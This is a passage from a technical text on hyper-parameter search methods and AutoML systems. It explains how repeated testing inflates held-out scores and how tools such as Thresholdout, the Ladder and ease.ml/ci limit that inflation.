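The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) models which settings are common among good results and which are common among the rest, rather than predicting results from settings. The version Thornton and colleagues used puts the best 15% of past trials in the good group. TPE estimates how densely each group covers the search space, with ℓ as the density of the good group and g as that of the rest. It then draws many candidates at random and tries the one with the smallest ratio g/ℓ, which has the highest expected improvement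 under this model.

For example, suppose a search over networks with one, two or three layers has finished 20 trials. The three best trials form the good group.

| Layers | Share of the 3 good trials | Share of the 17 others | Ratio g/ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 8 of 17 | no finite value |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 17 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 17 | 0.71 |

TPE would favour two layers in the next trial. Practical versions add a small amount to every count, so one layer remains possible. For a continuous setting such as the learning rate, TPE places a small bell curve on each value tried and adds the curves together.

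TPE handles conditional hyper-parameters easily, because each trial updates the estimates only for the hyper-parameters it used. But TPE estimates each hyper-parameter separately and multiplies the results, so it can overlook two values that work well only in combination.

### CMA-ES

Evolution strategies test a group of configurations at once and use the best ones to generate the next group. The best-known is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. It describes the promising region as a cloud with a centre, an overall size and a shape. In each round, the software draws a group of configurations from the cloud, trains and scores a model for each, and ranks the configurations. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half and stretches the cloud in the directions that led to good results. It also enlarges the cloud if the centre's recent moves went the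 same way, and shrinks it if they cancelled out.

Suppose the cloud for the image classifier is centred on a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.001, or (−2, −3) as powers of ten. The software draws six configurations, and the best three are (−1.6, −3.2), (−1.8, −3.4) and (−1.4, −3.0). If all three count equally, the new centre is their average, (−1.6, −3.2), which is a learning rate of about 0.025 and a penalty of about 0.0006. All three have a higher learning rate than the old centre, and none has a stronger penalty. If later rounds follow the same pattern, the cloud becomes long and thin in the direction of higher learning rates and weaker penalties, and the search moves faster that way.

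CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so one extremely bad result can't distort the search. All the configurations in a group can train at the same time. The method suits continuous hyper-parameters but needs changes to handle categorical or conditional ones, and it usually takes many trials to learn the shape of the distribution it samples from.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

The methods so far try to choose better configurations, while successive halving saves time by stopping poor ones early. It trains many configurations with a small training budget, keeps the best fraction, gives those a larger budget, and repeats until one is left.

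For example, a search could start with 27 random configurations of the image classifier and keep a third of them in each round. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Round | Configurations | Epochs each | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The search takes 108 epochs of training, while training all 27 configurations for 27 epochs each would take 729. If the software saves each network and continues its training in the next round instead of starting again, the total drops to 81.

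Successive halving saves computation by relying on early scores to predict later ones. A network with a low learning rate may have a 45% error after one epoch, compared with 30% for a faster-learning network, but still have the lower error after 27 epochs. Successive halving would probably discard the slower network in the first round.

Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting budgets. With a maximum of 27 epochs, it would start 27 configurations at 1 epoch, then 12 new ones at 3 epochs, 6 at 9 epochs and 4 at the full 27. The last four all train for the full 27 epochs, so a slow starter among them is not dropped early. In total, Hyperband tries 49 configurations in 423 epochs, compared with 1,323 if each were trained in full. BOHB, a later method that *ExaTune* also lists, keeps Hyperband's schedule but uses a model of earlier results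 to choose configurations instead of drawing them all at random.

### How the search methods compare

Koster and Sigrist compared these methods, except CMA-ES, on 59 public data sets. They tuned gradient-boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each search got 135 trials, except Hyperband, which got a similar amount of computation. They repeated the searches that involve chance 20 times. The table shows average scores on test data. A score of 1 is the best result any method reached on a data set, and the worst tenth of results score below 0.

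| Method | Predicting numbers (R²) | Predicting classes (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| SMAC | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| TPE | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Random search | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian-process search | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Grid search | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Hyperband | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Default settings, no search | 0.18 | 0.12 |

This scale makes small gaps look large. Random search came within about 0.4% of the best method's score, on average, on both kinds of task, while the default settings fell short by 4.6% when predicting numbers and 2.9% when predicting classes. For these models, running any reasonable search mattered more than choosing the best method. Koster and Sigrist also found that searches with fewer than about 100 trials gave worse results, regardless of method.

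Random search probably beat grid search partly because it searched a wider space. Grid search varied only four hyper-parameters and left the others at their defaults, and Koster and Sigrist found that all the hyper-parameters they studied had a noticeable effect. They suggest that Hyperband did poorly because scores after a few trees were poor predictors of scores after many. It might do better on neural networks whose early and late scores agree more closely. SMAC had the best average but was not the best on every data set, and the configuration with the best validation score does not always generalise best.

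None of these searches maps the whole search space. *ExaTune* tested a fine grid of learning rates and tree counts on a medical data set and compared the resulting map with 200 trials of random search and Bayesian optimisation. The trials missed all the structure the paper had marked on the map. A developer can therefore find a good configuration without learning why it works or how close it is to a bad one.

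### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search applies the same loop to the structure of a network. The developer defines the building blocks and the ways they may connect, and the software looks for the combination with the best validation score. AutoKeras, for example, can fit a Gaussian process to the results of earlier networks and use it to choose the next architecture. It can also use a greedy strategy that changes the best network so far.

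Testing every possible architecture is difficult because it takes so much computation. Suppose an image network has four positions, and each can hold one of five operations, such as a small filter, a large filter or a direct connection that skips the position. There are then 5⁴ = 625 possible architectures. If each needs 50 epochs of training, testing them all takes 31,250 epochs, and realistic search spaces are far larger.

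Weight sharing avoids training each architecture separately. The software builds one large network, often called a supernetwork, that contains all five operations at all four positions. It has only 20 sets of weights, and each of the 625 architectures is a path through it. At every training step, the software picks a path at random and updates only the weights on that path. It can then score any architecture on the validation set without further training, using the weights on its path. Finally, it trains the most promising architectures from scratch and compares them again.

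The shared weights are a compromise, since each operation has to work with many different neighbours. An architecture can score well with shared weights but turn out mediocre when trained alone, or score poorly with them but do well alone. The final round of separate training catches the overrated architectures but not the underrated ones, because the software has already dropped those.

Another version replaces the random choice with a weighted mix of all five operations at each position. The weights are continuous, so the software can adjust them by gradient descent on the validation loss, much as the gradient methods for penalties do. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest weight at each position. This makes the search faster, but the final network differs from the mixture that the software trained, so its accuracy may drop when the other operations are removed.

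### What a complete system adds

A search method returns one configuration. A complete AutoML system also prepares the data, combines several models and often reuses results from other data sets.

Data preparation includes filling in missing values, turning categories into numbers and creating new columns. AutoGluon 1.6, for instance, can add group averages as new columns, such as each customer's average purchase, and can prepare the data differently for each type of model.

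Combining models, or ensembling, uses trials that a plain search would discard. If one model overestimates a price by 4 and another underestimates it by 2, their average is off by only 1. A common method starts with the best single model and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the validation score of the average. The same model can be added more than once, which gives it more weight. In stacking, another model takes the first models' predictions as inputs and learns how much to rely on each. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of models for tables of data, found that ensembling and the choice of validation method strongly influenced the results.

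Meta-learning uses results from earlier data sets to choose promising configurations for the start of a search. The system might describe a new data set by its numbers of rows, columns and classes, find similar data sets in its records, and begin with the configurations that worked best on them. A simpler option is a portfolio, a fixed list of configurations that together did well on many earlier data sets.

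Auto-WEKA was one of the first systems to combine much of this. It searched over all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, an open-source machine-learning package, and over methods for selecting input columns. Ten of the algorithms were wrappers that modify another algorithm, and two could combine up to five others, so the search space included ensembles. On 21 data sets, Auto-WEKA often did much better than standard ways of choosing an algorithm and its settings.

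Auto-sklearn did the same for scikit-learn, a popular Python package. It also used SMAC, but combined the models it found into an ensemble. De Bie and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed human experts in one track of a 2015–2016 AutoML competition. Judging by the same competition, though, experts could make significant further gains by adjusting the models that the best systems produced. Commercial services followed, including Amazon's SageMaker in late 2017 and Google's Cloud AutoML, which used neural architecture search, in early 2018.

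### The strongest systems in 2025 and 2026

AutoGluon is a leading AutoML system for tabular data that users can run with three lines of code. Researchers usually compare such systems on *TabArena*. For its first edition, *TabArena* selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates and trained about 25 million models. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons.

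AutoGluon has become both faster and more accurate. The 1.6 release notes compare recent versions on TabArena's data sets:

| System | Elo | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.6, with a model restricted to non-commercial use | 1821 | 159 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, free for commercial use | 1745 | 137 |
| AutoGluon 1.5 | 1638 | 3,758 |
| AutoGluon 1.4 | 1516 | 8,869 |
| RealMLP, a neural network with tuning and ensembling | 1480 | 31,982 |

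Much of the change comes from tabular foundation models, which AutoGluon 1.6 includes. Developers pretrain these networks on a huge number of prediction tasks, often on artificial tables. The user then supplies a new table with labels on some rows. The network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights or tuning any hyper-parameters for that table.

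By September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a foundation model with default settings or an AutoML system. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a foundation model that scored 130 Elo points higher than AutoGluon 1.6, equivalent to winning about 68% of comparisons, in a fifth of the time. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) presented another that ranked first without any tuning, even in rankings that include AutoML systems. The strongest tuned and ensembled conventional models were more than 300 points behind it. Its lead over the next foundation model, LimiX-2, was much less clear, as the two were nearly even when compared directly.

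These models move much of the search from the user to the developer. Qu and colleagues tested and changed their design many times, and measured the effect of successive changes on 36 of TabArena's data sets. Training one copy of the largest version took about 11,600 hours of computing on high-end chips. Once the model is trained, anyone can apply it to a new table without running a search.

Tuning still has an advantage on some kinds of data. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 data sets and found that conventional models did best on large tables and on grouped data, where a model must make predictions for hospitals or customers absent from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 narrowed those gaps three months later, but tuned neural networks kept the highest scores on grouped, time-ordered and large data. Kumo Tabular then ranked first overall on the same benchmark, though its results were weakest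 on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. A developer with such data still has good reason to include tuned conventional models in the search.

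## How does repeated testing make a test result unreliable?

A search over configurations ends by picking the one with the best validation score. Each score depends partly on luck, because the held-out items are only a sample of the data the model will be used on. Repeated testing makes the best score less reliable, because the highest of many scores usually belongs to a model that was lucky. If a developer also uses earlier scores to build later models, those models can start to fit the held-out items themselves, which can distort the result far more.

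### Picking the best of many fixed models

Suppose a team trains 100 models before looking at any score, and each model would label 80% of new items correctly. The team tests them all on the same 1,000 held-out items, and the models make their mistakes independently of one another. Each score then has a standard error of

√(0.8 · 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring model should therefore get about 83.2% on the test, although it would get only 80% of new items right. The extra 3.2 points are selection bias, the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates the model's accuracy. If the team had picked one of the 100 models at random, its score would have been an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

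Selection bias can make a model appear to meet a requirement that it fails. The developer of the image classifier wanted an error of at most 5%. If 100 configurations all had a true error of 6%, the lowest error measured on the 1,000 validation images would probably be a little over 4%, within the developer's limit. Selection bias can also keep a better model from being chosen. If one of the team's 100 models had a true accuracy of 82% and the other 99 had a true accuracy of 80%, the better model would rank first only about one time in five.

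The bias grows slowly with the number of models. The best of 10 would show about 81.9%, and the best of 1,000 about 84%. More test items reduce the bias. With 10,000 items, the best of 100 models would show about 81%. The bias also shrinks when models make the same mistakes. If all 100 models failed on the same items, their scores would be identical and picking the highest would add no bias.

A general limit on the error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. For one model chosen before the n held-out items were drawn,

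P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n).

The chance that at least one of k models strays that far is no more than the sum of their separate chances, a step called the union bound. This multiplies the right-hand side by k. Setting the result equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

So the error grows as √(log(k)/n) for k models tested on n items. With 1,000 items and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 points for 100 and 8.0 points for 10,000. These margins are wider than the expected bias because they cover all the models at once, whatever their accuracy and however their mistakes overlap. In *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, Blum and Hardt (2015) also prove that no method of estimating the best model's performance from the same data can improve on this rate in the worst case.

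*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to account for multiple tests when the whole set of models is known and does not depend on the held-out data. Grid search and random search meet these conditions, since the software can list all their configurations before it sees a score.

### When a score shapes the next model

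In most development, the choice of what to test next depends on earlier results rather than a fixed list. Bayesian optimisation picks each configuration based on earlier scores, and the image classifier got its penalty because the first network had failed. Dwork and colleagues give hyper-parameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse, which means testing a new model on the same held-out data that produced the results used to shape it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how a competition team's score on the public leaderboard can keep improving while the true performance of its model does not.

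Repeated testing can make a result unreliable even when the labels are secret, because the scores carry information about the labels, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. If a test has two possible labels and two submissions differ on a single item, the submission that scores higher has the right label for that item. By changing one answer at a time, a developer could recover all 10,000 labels of a test set in 10,001 submissions and reach a perfect score with a model that had learned nothing.

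Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that does not depend on the held-out items. In an adaptive sequence, the developer uses the first model's score to choose the second model, which therefore depends on those items. The union bound over k models then no longer applies, even though the developer has submitted only k models.

Hardt and Recht explain how to repair the argument by counting every model that the developer might have submitted. Suppose the developer uses a fixed rule to choose each new model from the earlier scores. The first model is chosen before there are any scores, so there is only one possibility. Its score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct, and each value could lead to a different second model. Each of those could lead to 1,001 different third models. Three rounds of testing therefore involve up to 1 + 1,001 + 1,001² = 1,003,003 possible models.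 This list depends on the developer's rule but not on the held-out data, so the union bound applies to it.

After k rounds the list holds at most (n + 1)^k models. Putting that number in place of k in the earlier formula gives

ε = √(ln(2(n + 1)^k/δ) / (2n)) ≈ √(k · ln(n + 1) / (2n)).

The number of tests is now outside the logarithm instead of inside it, so for 100 models and 1,000 items the margin rises from 6.4 points to 59, which is too wide to be useful.

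The counting may overestimate the error, so a wide margin does not prove that the error is large. Blum and Hardt showed that any overestimate is small by describing a procedure whose error does grow as √(k/n).

### How to score 60% on coin flips

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items, and a coin flip decided whether each one is labelled 0 or 1. There is nothing to learn, so every model has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer who never looks at the items does the following:

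1. Submit 1,000 lists of random labels and note each score.
2. Flip every label in any list that scored below half.
3. For each item, take the label that most of the 1,000 lists now give, and submit the result.

The final submission is expected to score about 60%.

The derivation starts with a single random list. The number of correct labels in it averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of √n/2 = 50, so its accuracy is 50% give or take half a point. Flipping turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%, and after step 2 every list scores at least half. How far above half it lies, on average, is the mean absolute deviation of a bell curve, which is √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations:

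g = √(2/π) · 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn) ≈ 0.004.

Each flipped list is therefore right about any given item with probability 50.4%.

That advantage is tiny, but the vote adds up 1,000 of them. For any one item, the number of lists with the right label averages 504, with a standard deviation of √k/2 ≈ 15.8. The vote is correct if that number is above 500, which lies about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average. A bell curve puts 60% of its area above that point. In general, with Φ again standing for the area of the standard bell curve below a value,

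reported accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) · √(k/n),

where the last step holds when k is small compared with n. With k/n = 0.1 it gives a gain of 0.316/3.14, or about 10 points. The square root appears because the combined advantage of the lists grows in proportion to k/√n, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k.

If each random list also contained guesses for items outside the test set, the majority vote on these new items would still be no better than random guessing, because the scores used to decide which lists to flip had nothing to do with those items.

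The table compares this procedure with simply choosing the best random list. Both use the same submissions and the same 10,000 items.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list, expected score | Majority vote, expected score | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The developer chose the 1,000 lists without seeing any score, so the ordinary union bound covers them. With 95% probability, all their scores lie within 2.3 points of 50%. Only the last submission, the vote, is adaptive, and only its score exceeds that margin. It depends on whether each of the 1,000 lists is flipped, so it could have been any of 2^1,000 votes. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) show in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that if the held-out data can affect a model only by selecting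 one of M descriptions fixed in advance, the union bound holds with M in place of k. With M = 2^1,000, the margin is 18.7 points, which covers the vote's 10-point error.

Blum and Hardt's original version discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, which leaves about 500 votes in this example and lowers the expected score to about 57%. They simulated it with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final vote's leaderboard score rose well above chance, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. The developer didn't need to know which labels the leaderboard used. Rounding the scores hardly helps, because the procedure works as long as each reported score is accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time. Hardt later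 gave a full proof of the √(k/n) result in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), and a short program that flips the low-scoring lists, as above.

### What the worst case proves

Because one counterexample rules out a general guarantee, nobody can promise an error much below √(k/n) if all they know about a model is that its developer tested k times on the same n items and could see every score. To keep that limit fixed, the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of tests. For models chosen in advance, it only has to grow with the logarithm of their number. Four times as many adaptive tests can double the error, whereas doubling the margin of error for a fixed list of 100 models would take expanding the list to more than six trillion.

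A developer who tests 1,000 times will not necessarily overstate accuracy by 10 points. The vote uses every score only to fit chance patterns in the labels. A developer who strengthens a penalty after a poor score also learns something about the held-out items, but the new model still gets its parameters from the training data, and the change may well help on new items. Ordinary tuning also tries a fairly small range of models compared with all the ways of labelling 10,000 items.

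Some common practices come closer to the vote. Hardt and Recht note that the vote resembles ensembling. The models in an AutoML system's ensemble usually have real skill, but choosing them by validation score also favours lucky ones. Dwork and colleagues describe an older example, Freedman's paradox, from a simulation published in 1983. An analyst with no intention of cheating picks the input variables that seem related to the outcome, then fits a regression to those variables on the same data. The regression shows statistically significant relationships even when no variable is really related to the outcome.

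Repeated testing also inflates a score more slowly when there are more possible labels. With two labels, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, which is why flipping works. With 1,000 labels, a wrong guess rules out only one of them. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of tests needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. They also tried to inflate a score on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, using 50,000 test images. Their most effective method started from a good model and voted only between its two most likely labels for each image. It gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, whereas the same ratio of submissions to test items gives 10 points on coin flips. They think a well-intentioned developer is less likely to stumble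 on a method this sophisticated.

Allouah and Duchi ran a version of the vote on four sets of tests for language models, each covering five to ten tasks. Their submissions were routers, which are rules that send each question to one of two existing language models. They generated thousands of random routers, got limited feedback on them from one part of the test data, and combined them by majority vote. They kept another part of the test data aside.

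The stricter form of feedback showed the developer a score only when a router set a new overall record. The richer form showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier router had done at least as well on all of them. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between scores on the reused and fresh data was at least 2.0 to 7.2 points with the stricter feedback and at least 4.6 to 11.9 points with the richer feedback, depending on the benchmark. With the richer feedback, the final router beat all the original models on the reused data but not on the fresh data in an average of 95% of trials. So the effect can also occur when labels aren't random, and releasing separate scores for each task can make it worse.

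These were still deliberate attempts to inflate a score, with up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Bertran and colleagues observe that years of adaptive reuse have produced surprisingly little overfitting in practice. Statisticians had advised keeping test sets locked away. Researchers instead put them on the internet for anyone to use, and the benchmarks continued to support real progress, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

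## How can a test set be reused and still support a guarantee?

The vote on coin-flip labels worked because the developer saw 1,000 exact scores and could combine them. A developer who learns less from each test has less to combine, so the same test set can support more tests. Methods for reusing a test set differ mainly in what they show the developer and how many labels they need.

### One use per test set

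The simplest rule is to score one finished model on a test set and then retire the set. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly. With the image classifier's 2,000 test images, the measured error lies within 3 points of the true error with 95% probability. This margin is wide for a target of 5%, because the measured error would have to be 2% or lower before the developer could be confident of meeting it.

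If the network fails the test, the next one needs new test images to have the same guarantee. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents that propose changes to themselves. Each candidate is final before anyone collects the fresh sample used to test it. This preserves the guarantee, but the amount of data to label grows with every candidate.

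### Nested cross-validation

Some projects have too little data to set any aside for testing. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) studied this situation with artificial gene measurements. Each data set had 40 samples in two groups, with 6,000 measurements per sample. The groups did not really differ, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% error on new samples. Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest cross-validation error on each data set. It was below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets for one kind and on 38% for the other.

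Their remedy was to treat tuning as part of training and repeat all of it inside a second, outer cross-validation. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to earlier work by Stone, but credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be in practice. For the image classifier, with 10,000 images and 20 configurations to compare, nested cross-validation could go as follows:

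1. Cut the images into five outer parts of 2,000 and set one part aside.
2. Compare the 20 configurations by five-fold cross-validation on the other 8,000 images. This takes 100 training runs.
3. Train the winning configuration on all 8,000 images and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four outer parts and average the five errors.

The estimate takes 5 × 101 = 505 training runs. The developer still has no final model, so the software tunes once more on all 10,000 images and trains the best configuration, which brings the total to 606. Ordinary cross-validation would have needed only the last 101 runs.

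The five rounds may pick five different configurations, so the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one network, as Wainer and Cawley (2018) point out in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*. Across 115 data sets and 12 algorithms, they also found that ordinary cross-validation usually picked an algorithm that was, for practical purposes, as good as the one nested cross-validation picked, provided the algorithms had few hyper-parameters to tune. A developer who only wants to choose an algorithm can therefore often skip the outer loop, but it is still needed to report a reliable error rate.

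Even without tuning, cross-validation measures a particular model's error less well than developers may assume. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that it estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because each item is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different parts of the data are correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that they also call nested cross-validation, although its purpose is to get the width of the interval right. It requires many rounds of cross-validation, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized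 Regression* (2026) aims to reduce that computation for one family of models.

Nested cross-validation accounts only for the choices that the software repeats inside the loop. If the developer reads the result, widens the search space and runs everything again, the outer parts have influenced the new procedure. This adaptive reuse can make the estimate too favourable again.

### The reusable holdout

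The reusable holdout allows a person to keep making choices. The developer works freely with the training set but can reach the holdout set only through a program, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout. For each model the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
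3. If the gap is smaller, it reports the training accuracy, which the developer already knew.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose a network gets 94% on the training images and 92% on the holdout. The program reports 94%, and the developer learns only that the two figures are close. If another network gets 98% on the training images and 88% on the holdout, the program might report 88.4%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

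The noise makes the program differentially private, which means that changing any single holdout item would hardly alter the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about particular items, and a developer needs such details to fit chance patterns in the holdout. The number of models the program can check may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

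Dwork and colleagues tried this on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels and 10,000 meaningless input variables. Their simulated analyst kept variables that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the best 500. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier scored over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst got a valid estimate, within the 4 points the threshold allows. In a second version, where 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

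The experiment used less noise and a smaller holdout set than the proof requires. With the constants in the theorem, checking 100 models to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 5.5 million holdout examples for each unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. The theorem shows how the required holdout size grows. A developer who runs the program on a few thousand examples is relying on the experiment rather than the theorem's guarantee.

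### The Ladder

In a competition, organisers mostly need to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this purpose. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set step, only if the score beats the previous best by that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. A competitor therefore gets the same answer whether their model is slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

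This limits how much 1,000 submissions can reveal. With a step of 5 points, the best score can improve only about 20 times, so a complete record of the leaderboard has to list only which submissions set a new best and what they scored. By Blum and Hardt's count, about 358 bits are enough. Recording all 1,000 exact scores on a test set of 10,000 items would take about 13,300 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of models the competitor might have submitted, and the union bound has to cover them all. With these numbers, the bound gives a margin of about 16 points for the Ladder, including the 5-point step, and 68 points for exact scores.

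A margin of 16 points is still too wide to rank competitors, but the Ladder does much better in practice. Among 1,000 random lists of labels, only seven or eight would be expected to set a new record, so the vote has few lists to combine. Blum and Hardt adapted the vote to use only those lists, and the reported score still rose no more than luck would explain, given the number of random lists submitted.

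A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder sets it from the data. It compares the new model with the best one so far on each item, and checks whether the overall gain is large relative to the variation in those differences. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. In the final top ten, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm in such cases, but not that it would correct the rankings in a contest with serious overfitting.

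The Ladder protects a single ranking. Suppose three models, submitted in order, have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Ranked by average error, the third sets no record. But if users can weight the tasks as they like, each model is the best under some weighting, and the leaderboard has to report all three. Allouah and Duchi proved that with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set size still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of log k, the size has to grow with √k. Their Frontier Ladder, which reports a model only if it clearly improves the best result under some weighting, achieves these rates up to constants and logarithmic factors, but it still needs the larger test set when there are many criteria.

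### Counting pass/fail histories

A test reveals even less if it returns only pass or fail. That result can lead to only two different next models, whereas an exact score on 1,000 items could lead to 1,001. H tests therefore have at most 2^H possible sequences of results, and a union bound over those sequences is valid. The bound still holds if the developer makes random choices, provided the randomness is independent of the test set.

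Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a working system on this argument. For a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the number of labels is

n = (H · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality in one direction only, so the factor of 2 inside the logarithm disappears. If the developers never see the verdicts, ln H replaces H · ln 2. The table gives the number of labels needed for a failure probability of 0.0001.

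| Use of the test set | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 46,000 | 1,843 |
| 32 tests, verdicts hidden from developers | 63,000 | 2,536 |
| 32 tests, every verdict released | 157,000 | 6,279 |
| 32 tests, a fresh set for each | 2,028,000 | 81,152 |

At a tolerance of one point, each further verdict released adds about 3,500 labels to the number required. If exact scores were released instead, the same counting would require about 2.4 million labels. That is more than 32 fresh sets would require, so reuse would save no labels.

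The number of histories also falls if one kind of verdict is rare. In a mode that Renggli and colleagues call hybrid, developers see every failure, but the first pass retires the test set. Until then, the only possible history is an unbroken run of failures, so 32 tests need 63,000 labels, the same number as when verdicts are hidden. This mode suits a condition that is hard to meet, such as a gain of 10 points, because the team has to replace the test set every time a model passes.

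### How ease.ml/ci works

In conventional software, continuous integration means programmers frequently merge their changes into shared code, and every change triggers automatic tests. With ease.ml/ci, an integration team writes the condition that a new model must meet and supplies the test set, while a development team submits models. The condition can refer to the accuracy of the new and old models and the share of predictions on which they differ. Before anyone starts labelling, the software calculates how many labels the condition requires.

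Suppose the new model must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of 1 point. It passes if the measured gain is above 3 points and fails if the gain is below 1 point. A gain between 1 and 3 points is inconclusive, and the integration team decides beforehand how to treat such cases. Counting them as failures protects users from models that are not really better, but it also rejects some that are.

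The system counts the tests. When a test set has been used the planned number of times, such as 32, the system alerts the integration team to supply a new one. The old set then goes to the developers, who can study the models' mistakes on it and use it as a validation set. If the team wants the test results hidden, the system sends them to an e-mail address that the developers cannot access.

The most obvious objection is the amount of labelling required. Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could manage 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month, which two to four engineers can produce in a day at two seconds per label. At that rate, one person can produce the 6,279 labels for a 5-point tolerance in about three and a half hours, and the 157,000 for a 1-point tolerance in about eleven working days. Comparing a new model with an old one takes even more labels, because both accuracies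 are uncertain. With 32 released verdicts and a 1-point tolerance, the comparison requires about 642,000 labels.

The team needs far fewer examples when the two models mostly agree. On items where they give the same answer, the difference in accuracy is zero and adds no uncertainty. If at most 10% of predictions change, 67,000 examples are enough instead of 642,000. The team can find where the predictions differ without labels, so it can label only those items, about 2,200 for each new model. At five seconds per label, this takes three hours.

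Renggli and colleagues replayed eight successive models from a 2019 contest on detecting emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 test items for seven hidden comparisons at a 2-point tolerance. Agreement between the models reduced the number needed enough that the contest's 5,509 items were sufficient. Under all three conditions they tried, the system kept the seventh model rather than the eighth, in line with the models' accuracy on the test data.

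### The overfitting meter

Developers inspect the validation set item by item and soon begin to overfit it, which a pass or fail result doesn't measure. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes a companion system, ease.ml/meter, that measures this overfitting as two gaps. The gap between a model's validation and test scores is simple to compute. The gap between its test score and its true performance is unknown, so the system keeps it below a chosen limit by making the test set large enough.

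After each model, the developer sees which of several ranges the first gap falls into. If the meter shows a first gap of 0 to 5 points and the limit on the second gap is 1 point, the validation score is at most 6 points from the true score, with the stated confidence. A high reading means the developer needs a new validation set. The system asks for a new test set once the developer has evaluated the planned number of models.

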